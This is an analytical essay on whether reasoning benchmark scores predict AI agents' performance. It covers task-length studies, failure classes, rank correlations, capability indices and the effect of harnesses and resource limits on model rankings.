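### Lengthening tasks that agents can already do

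In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied the length of tasks in which actions have effects. They define length as the smallest number of actions that would complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions, so the task's length is eight even if an agent needs fifty.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. For command-line and database work, they added steps that every correct solution must include, such as another permission check. For websites and a simulated pair of robot arms, they combined separate tasks into one. One combined web task requires the model to find what customers say about a brush and how much the latest cancelled and latest pending orders cost.

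GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both got worse as tasks got longer in all four settings, gradually at first and then abruptly. The web and command-line results probably exaggerate GPT-5-mini's decline, because the researchers chose starting tasks that it had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes would have been lucky, so it would have failed a few of the same tasks on a second attempt even if they hadn't been made longer.

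The robot results are the most detailed:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

In this part of the benchmark, the model receives the positions of three cubes and writes a complete plan before either arm moves, so it never sees the result of an action. This part belongs under "information given" in the two-by-two table, and the fall in success comes from length alone. Compounding of independent errors can't explain the fall, because at 92.6% success per task, GPT-5-mini would drop to 7.4% only after about 34 tasks in a row. Joining the tasks must have made them harder. A model can plan each pick-up correctly and still tell an arm to grasp a second cube while that arm is holding the first, as in one of the paper's examples.

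### Seven ways to fail

Wang and colleagues defined seven classes of failure to find out why runs failed. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled all 1,995 failures. On a set of 40, its agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, higher than the agreement between the two experts, so its labels may reflect that annotator's habits. Forty runs are also too few to check the rarer classes.

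The last column below is an inference from the definitions, not something the study tested.

| Class | What goes wrong | Could a reasoning question reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Wrong steps, or right steps in the wrong order | Often, by asking for the plan |
| Instruction | The agent misreads or drops part of the request | Yes |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | Partly, but the prompt usually supplies the fact |
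| Environment | The agent doesn't notice that a command failed or a page changed | Only whether it understands the error message, not whether it looks |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an early instruction that is still in its context | Only with a very long prompt |
| Memory limitation | The agent needs something that has dropped out of its context | No |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on its own earlier mistake | Partly, if the question includes a flawed history |

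On command-line tasks, GPT-5-mini failed mostly because of planning errors (58% of its failures) and memory limitations (25%), while Claude 4 Sonnet failed mostly because of environment errors (44%) and instruction errors (23%). A better memory system might therefore help GPT-5-mini a good deal but Claude 4 Sonnet very little. These shares are approximate because the planning errors total about 1,020 when added up by setting and about 1,140 when added up by model. Some captions also name older models than the text does.

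Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they break failures down by setting and by model but not by length. Memory failures should become more common in longer tasks, since a short run rarely fills the context. The robot tasks offer some support for the claim about planning, since success fell steeply with length and 95% of the failures were planning errors. But the model only writes a plan in these tasks, so it has few other ways to fail.

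History error accumulation, the failure category closest to compounding, makes up 0.1% of command-line failures, or about one run, and none of the failures elsewhere. Compounding may be more common than these figures suggest, because a chain of errors has to begin with some other kind of mistake, such as a bad plan, and the labels may record only that first mistake.

### What a reasoning test would miss

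The paper's short examples show which failures a reasoning test would and wouldn't have predicted. Wang and colleagues say they wrote the examples around known patterns of failure, so they illustrate the classes of failure but don't show how common each one is.

In one example, an agent has to report how many reviews a shop has received. It opens a list of products, reads "126 records found" and answers 126, which is the number of rows in the list, not the number of reviews. The model drew a wrong inference from text it had read, and a question that included the same page would expose the same error.

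In one case, an agent asked to count files saves a list of them to a new file. The screen stays blank because the output went to the file, but the agent concludes that there are no files and answers zero. It could have checked its result by opening the list with one more command. A reasoning question would include the list in the prompt, so the model wouldn't need to make that check and would probably count the entries correctly.

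It is also hard to write a single question that reproduces an agent losing track of what it has found or done. A web agent reads that the latest cancelled order cost $365.42 and moves to another page before reporting it. It then looks for the order again as if it had never seen the total. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes such behaviour partly to harness design. Most harnesses keep the work, the state of the task and the agent's assessment of its progress in one growing context, so if the agent wrongly concludes that a step is finished, the error affects later decisions. The paper proposes keeping a separate record of the task's state. An agent repairing a broken server would make an equivalent mistake if it assumed that a restart had worked when the system had refused permission, and based every later command on that assumption.

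A review benchmark comes closer, because it can require the model to judge whether a finished run contains an unchecked result. But its instructions still direct the model to look for faults, while an agent in the middle of a run has to decide for itself that something needs checking.

### Is acting just reasoning, repeated?

Someone could object that these failures can be explained without a separate ability. Each command a model issues answers the question of what to do next, given the record so far. Stopping early is a wrong answer to "is the job finished?", and losing state is careless reading of a long prompt. For any single step, this is true by construction, because a model given the exact record of a run as a question, with the same settings, is as likely to choose each command as it was in the run. A reasoning benchmark with enough such questions should then predict how well the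 model acts.

Several results support this view. Performance declines steeply on ProloNg and the robot plans even though neither involves interaction, so at least some of what looks like an agent's weakness is a weakness in long reasoning. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training, as expected if long tasks mostly require the same skills as short ones. The tasks were Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, so the finding may not extend to tasks whose later steps differ from earlier ones.

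Other results count against it. In GSM-Agent, the tasks weren't long and both conditions used the same documents and arithmetic, yet models that were nearly perfect in one condition were nearly 50 points apart in the other. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested ten models on chains of tasks and found that reasoning depth and error recovery were only partly correlated. GPT-5 led on both, but some smaller models recovered well at only moderate depth.

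An experiment by Dahal and colleagues can be interpreted either way. They separated the work from decisions about which results to trust, what to try next and when to stop. In one harness, the model made each decision in a single call, using the accumulated history. In the other, it assessed progress, proposed options and weighed their cost before assigning work, and it carried forward a short summary instead of the whole history. Both harnesses used the same kind of workers and had an allowance of 1,200 model calls. On ProgramBench, in which agents reconstruct programs, the programs GPT-5.5 reconstructed passed an average of 63.7% of the tests with the first harness and 71.5% with the second.

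GPT-5.5 had the same programming ability in both harnesses, so the difference of nearly eight points must come from how it managed the run. But it managed the run by reasoning about a shorter and better-organised text, as the objection would predict. The staged harness also helped on LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning problems in several subjects, so deciding what to trust and when to stop seems to matter in long reasoning too. The second harness changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. The extra deliberation also uses up calls, so it could make results worse when the budget is small.

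Acting probably draws on the same underlying ability as reasoning, but a score on GPQA or GSM8K doesn't necessarily measure how well a model will act, because an agent's own choices determine which questions it faces. A reasoning benchmark usually supplies the facts and tests only the last step of a task. In GSM-Agent, DeepSeek-V3 could have solved almost every problem if it had been given the facts, but it found all the facts it needed for only 8% of the problems.

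## How closely the two kinds of score agree

The ranking of the newest models changes from one benchmark to the next, though it should stay roughly the same across both kinds of benchmark if acting draws on the same ability as reasoning. The table below covers the autumn of 2026. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from Anthropic, and Opus 5.5 scores slightly lower, 64.8%, on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard. The last row covers November's new models and comes from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields.

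| Benchmark | What the model does | Date | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers very hard mathematics questions | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra first |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert questions and can use tools | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discovers the rules of small games by playing them | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra first |
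| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes command-line tasks | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) ahead of GPT-6 Astra (57.9%) |
| GDPx | Completes professional tasks | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra first |

These reversals occur within each kind of benchmark, so they don't match the division between reasoning and acting. Among the question sets, GPT-6 Astra leads on FrontierMath but trails a Claude model on Humanity's Last Exam. Among the tests that require actions, it leads on ARC-AGI-3 but trails on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Two of these tests are also hard to classify, because models can use tools to look things up during Humanity's Last Exam, and ARC-AGI-3 is interactive but needs almost no practical knowledge.

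The subject of the tasks may matter as much as their format. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering, one of the benchmark's eleven fields. So a model's standing can vary by subject even within one agentic benchmark.

Rankings tend to change less from one benchmark to another among models from the same company than among models from different companies. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects the developers' own claims, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on almost every capability Anthropic tested, including FrontierSWE v2, where it scores 69.9% to Opus 5.5's 62.3%. But in the same set of results, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

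Two agentic benchmarks can also rank models in the same order. Four models appear both in the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results and on the August 2026 leaderboard of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own work. Both benchmarks rank them in this order: GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra. Two unrelated tests would put four models in the same order only one time in 24. However, the same team built both benchmarks, and Sol leads Fable 5 by one point or less on both.

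### Rank correlation depends on which models are compared

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. The usual version, Spearman's, uses each model's position on the two tests. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which is useful because a gain from 90% to 95% on one test may represent more progress than a gain from 40% to 60% on another.

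Here is an example with seven imaginary models:

| Model | Year | Reasoning score | Agentic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10% | 2% |
| B | 2023 | 25% | 8% |
| C | 2024 | 45% | 20% |
| D | 2025 | 65% | 40% |
| E | 2026 | 84% | 62% |
| F | 2026 | 86% | 60% |
| G | 2026 | 88% | 58% |

Five of the models have the same rank on both tests, while E and G each differ by two places. The sum of d² is therefore 8, and the rank correlation is 1 − 48/336, or 0.86. Among the three newest models, E, F and G, the correlation is −1. Adding five more old models in matching order would raise the overall correlation to 0.97, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between E, F and G. The overall correlation is high because models have improved on both tests over the years, while the newest models are close enough that small differences decide their order.

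Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks in its public collection and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's write-up swaps the last two figures at one point and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17. On this evidence, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even those in a different subject.

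Epoch AI's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so the 0.68 isn't a correlation between reasoning and agentic benchmarks. The coding category can include both short programming questions and long software repairs, which means some comparisons between the two kinds of test fall within a single category.

Epoch AI also warns that the ages of the models affect how closely benchmark scores agree. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Rankings can differ more when all the models come from the past year or two. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

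### A hundred short questions as a substitute for an agentic test

Comparing models of similar age is more informative. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 14 models' agentic scores from short questions. Most of the models came out within about eight months of one another. The researchers wanted a cheaper way to estimate agentic scores. At their prices, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 once through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, whereas short questions cost from under a cent to about 12 cents each.

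They set one model aside and used the other 13 to choose 100 questions from about 60,000, taken from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. They chose some questions because the results closely tracked the models' agentic scores. For others, they also considered how much a question contributed to the main patterns in the whole table of results. They then fitted a formula that turned the answers into a predicted agentic score and applied it to the model they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the 14 models and each of four agentic benchmarks:

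| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

GAIA's questions require browsing and other tools. SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to the bug reports, and in SWT-Bench the agent has to write tests that expose a bug.

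An average rank correlation of 0.81 is strong evidence that scores on short questions carry information about agentic ability, especially since general progress over the years can't explain it. But about one pair of models in six is still ranked in the wrong order, and buyers are most likely to compare models with close scores.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the least accurate ranking. This can happen if the models' scores are close together, because an error of two points can then change their order. Song and colleagues also refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the agentic scores to avoid fitting it to lucky results. Without this step, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.67 to 0.39.

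Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 test the understanding of images, including visual puzzles, although the software tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models, while most of the models could already handle the code questions. Because the puzzles don't resemble the software tasks, a developer could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it better at repairing software.

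The method can also use questions that better agents tend to get wrong, because it considers how strongly each question is linked to the agentic score, whether positively or negatively, and its formula can give a question a negative weight. *PACE* therefore shows that a carefully chosen mixture of answers predicts agentic scores, but a model's total on an ordinary reasoning benchmark could be a much poorer guide.

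None of the four agentic benchmarks has tasks as long as the largest in MirrorCode, so *PACE* doesn't show whether short questions can predict success on very long tasks. Song and colleagues caution that the predictions may be less accurate for models built or trained differently from the original 14, and recommend updating that set regularly.

### An index of general capability

Correlations compare benchmarks two at a time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It treats the expected score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability:

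expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

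The index's rank correlation with the individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some agreement is inevitable because the index is built from those benchmarks. Even so, the actual scores are generally close to the index's predictions, which would be unlikely if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to find out where a model is unusually strong. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Such a model is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but weaker elsewhere.

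Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this comparison to Anthropic's models. Most generations, including recent ones, show the advantage in software engineering. The weakness in math may be shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general index. The general index also includes the specialised benchmarks, which brings the two scores closer together, so the real difference between a model's software ability and its other abilities may be larger than the measured gap.

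Small differences of this kind matter only among models of nearly the same general ability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-point advantage in one subject equals about two and a half months of progress. That could easily change which of two models ranks higher if they were released within a few months of each other, but not if they were released two years apart. Long leads have also become rarer. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and as of July 2026, no later model had led for as long, according to Epoch AI.

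### What remains after general ability

Principal component analysis finds patterns across many scores. Suppose a chart plots each model's mathematics score against its agentic score. If models with higher mathematics scores also tend to have higher agentic scores, the points form a long, thin diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is at right angles to it. In this simple case, a model's position along the first component depends on the sum of its two scores, and its position along the second depends on the difference between them.

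Principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the weighted scores to form a component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. Reasoning and agentic benchmarks therefore both contribute to a common measure of general ability.

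These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting what happens in pictures of physical scenes | −0.28 |
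| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general ability would predict. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-4o-mini and the far stronger GPT-5, which is possible because the component leaves out general ability.

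This is some evidence that agentic ability can vary separately, but the component doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from acting. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, standard examples of the two kinds of benchmark, don't have large weights in it, and two of the three negative weights are on vision tests. The companies also differ in many ways, so a pattern that separates Claude models from OpenAI models could have several causes.

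The second component could also be partly noise. It was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared the components with those in random data of the same shape. Many models had missing scores, which Epoch AI estimated from the five most similar models. This probably makes the common pattern look stronger, because the estimated scores follow it by design. The analysis dates from late 2025, so it doesn't cover the models in the table at the start of this section.

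### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026, another group extended the ECI from one ability to four. In their version, each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a model's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its four abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. The formula also allows for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it almost exclusively:

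- Fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath and tests of chemistry and biology.
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks, including SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- Legacy question answering: older benchmarks on which models score near the maximum.

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single index did. This result supports a separate agentic ability, but the four-ability version also splits reasoning benchmarks among the other three abilities. A model could rank higher on GPQA than on ARC-AGI-2, even though both test reasoning.

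Some of this split comes from the researchers' decision to fit nine levels of human performance alongside the models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. An ability that separates people from models may be less useful for comparing models with each other.

The data alone are also too thin to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program gave different sets of abilities. The researchers got one consistent set only after they required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed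 the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently. For those models, the difference was in the agentic ability. The results for the leading models stayed the same.

### When the correlation disappears

Two other studies found little or no agreement between agentic scores and scores on tests that involve no action. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of up to 12 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, including GSM8K, with their results on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-Bench. Most correlations were negative, so models that scored higher on the five tests tended to do slightly worse as agents.

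But the two sets of scores come from different versions of each model. The short tests used base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The agentic tests used the finished models. If two companies started from equally good base models and trained them for very different purposes, their agentic scores could differ, and the comparison would wrongly treat that difference as a failure of the short tests.

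The models also had similar scores on the short tests. Like models E, F and G in the imaginary example, six of them scored close together, between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their SWE-bench Verified scores ranged over 30 points. Qin and colleagues also took the scores from developers' reports, which were missing some results and weren't all based on the same harness.

Their own benchmark converts records of successful agent runs into questions. In one type, the model reads the first few steps and chooses the best plan for the next one. Scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with SWE-bench Verified scores, even though base models answered the questions and finished models did the agentic tasks. Scores on a question-based benchmark can therefore predict agentic performance if the questions are about the decisions an agent has to make.

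That result also needs some caution, because Qin and colleagues built several types of software question from SWE-bench's own material, and a model familiar with that material would have an advantage on both tests. The comparison also included fewer models, because some companies hadn't released their base models. Still, scores on the web research questions also correlated with SWE-bench Verified scores, which shared software material can't explain.

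Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on General AgentBench, a collection of tasks in search, coding, tool use and reasoning. They found mostly weak correlations between these results and scores on three tests in which the model reads a long text supplied entirely in the prompt. Those three tests mainly measure reading and retrieval, so the weak correlations may not hold for GPQA or FrontierMath.

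The calculation also can't show whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. For every pair of models, Li and colleagues measured the gap between the two models' scores on each benchmark, ignoring which model was ahead, and then correlated the gaps across benchmarks. If one model beats another by 20 points on a long-text benchmark and loses to it by 20 on a coding benchmark, the method counts this as agreement.

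The table below compares models' ranks using published scores from General AgentBench. The agentic rank is based on the average score for search, coding and tool use, with each task offering only its own tools. MathHay, the benchmark's reasoning part, asks mathematical questions about long documents and provides no tools.

| Model | Rank on long texts | Rank on MathHay | Agentic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
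| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

The rank correlation with the agentic tasks is 0.48 for long texts and 0.02 for MathHay. The first is higher than "weak" would suggest, and the second is the clearest sign here that reasoning and agentic scores diverge. But with only ten models, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone raises the MathHay correlation to 0.25.

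These results are compatible with Epoch AI's 0.73 and the 0.81 in *PACE*. Epoch AI's figure is raised by including models of very different ages, and Song and colleagues chose their questions to predict agentic scores. Qin and colleagues and Li and colleagues used existing tests unchanged on a few models from a short period. A reasoning benchmark can therefore distinguish this year's models well from those of two years ago but predict poorly which of this year's models makes the best agent.

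### One deep ability, or many trained together

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on so many benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each one separately, but they improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

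Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined performance in both, the models should have improved at both together. But this evidence is weak because the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

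DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly to reason through problems with checkable answers, but also trained V3.2 on many agentic tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, R1 beat V3.2 on MathHay by 47% to 35%, while V3.2 beat R1 by 43% to 28% on the average of the three agentic areas. The difference was largest in τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, where V3.2 scored 55% and R1 20%. These results are consistent with the difference in training, though V3.2 is also newer and differs in other ways.

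Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing models of about the same size. The base version of GLM-4.5-Air scored about 20% higher than the base version of Llama 4 Scout on their software questions and 19% higher on web research. The researchers attribute such gaps to training data chosen with agents in mind. But they didn't train two models that differed only in their data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

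Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, also points towards the contingent world. Such data would seem unnecessary if general improvement carried over to every task. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence than Claudiness, but not conclusive. A developer might buy specialised data to get ahead in one industry and find that the training also helps elsewhere.

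The smaller mathematics gap in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could exist because Anthropic trained them more on mathematics, or because its work on other skills carried over. The visual puzzles in *PACE* may likewise predict software repair because both depend on one ability, or because the companies with the most money train their models well for both.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they couldn't have practised and checking whether the results follow general capability. If they did, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a particular model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which creates a selection effect.

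The answer would matter to someone choosing a model to administer a server that runs unusual in-house software. In a deep world, the model that leads on public benchmarks would probably also be the best at this job. In a contingent world, its lead might extend only to work that resembles its training, so the owner would have to test the candidates on the software itself.

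## Test conditions that change the order of models

Anyone who tests models on in-house software still has to choose a harness, a time limit and a rule for success, and these choices can change which model ranks first. Such choices also affect scores on public benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day, in tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

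### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 gives the model a series of small games without instructions and scores it on how few actions it needs to finish them, compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

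| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the effort setting from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the other harness, so the effect of one setting can depend on another. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

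The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had published the same comparison itself. The comparison gives Astra a lead of 92 points, but the lead is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's poor score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing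 its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

Other companies' models may gain as much from a change of harness. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.95% in the harness it develops, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, Opus 5 is more than 30 points behind Astra in the Standard harness but level with it when each model uses a harness that suits it.

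ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface makes results comparable, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should cope with those conditions. OpenAI instead recommends testing models with the settings its customers get. Using the same harness for every model can still favor some of them, since a harness that discards reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on it most.

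GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the most useful comparison for command-line work because several testers ran it on the same 89 tasks. The scores below come from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which reports tests by an independent company, and from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), which collects the developers' own figures.

| Tester | Harness | GPT-5.5's score |
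|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own set-up | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Codex | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Factory | 57.3% |

Only comparisons between scores from the same tester come close to isolating the effect of the harness. Terminal-Bench found that GPT-5.5 scored 5 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, while Vals AI found that it scored 19 points lower. The two testers' Terminus 2 scores are close, so they probably ran Codex with different settings. Naming the harness is therefore not enough to make a score reproducible.

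Terminal-Bench also ran six models both in their own company's harness and in Terminus 2:

| Model | Company's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

Five of the six models scored higher in their own company's harness than in Terminus 2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 points lower, so it trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.4 points in Google's harness but leads it by 4.1 in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also swap places, but the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance.

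The developers' own figures disagree more, and each company reports a higher score for its own model. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic tested both models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.5.

The tools available to a model can affect its score even on questions that don't require any. Li and colleagues tested models on General AgentBench first with only the tools for each task, then with the tools for all tasks. On MathHay, the benchmark's set of mathematical questions about long documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.3% to 24.0%, and from second place among ten models to last. GPT-5 stayed at 64.0%. Averaged over the whole benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below both Gemini 2.5 models with the separate tools but above them with the shared set.

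### Memory, time and tokens

Unlike a model answering a plain question, an agent can run out of memory or disk space partway through a task. Anthropic noticed that resource limits can affect scores when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official ones. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended memory, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

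Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six levels of resources. These are three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

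Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were succeeding with methods that the smaller allowance had ruled out. On a task to fit a Bayesian network, for example, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. This can work under a generous limit, but under a tight one it uses up the memory before they have written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which takes far less memory.

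The experiment shows that resources change scores, but not that they change rankings, because the order would stay the same if every model gained 6 points. Anthropic found gains of different sizes among its own models and hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

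Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits using Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose a setting that did not affect the scores. This led to the eight-hour limit, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, also ran these calibration experiments.

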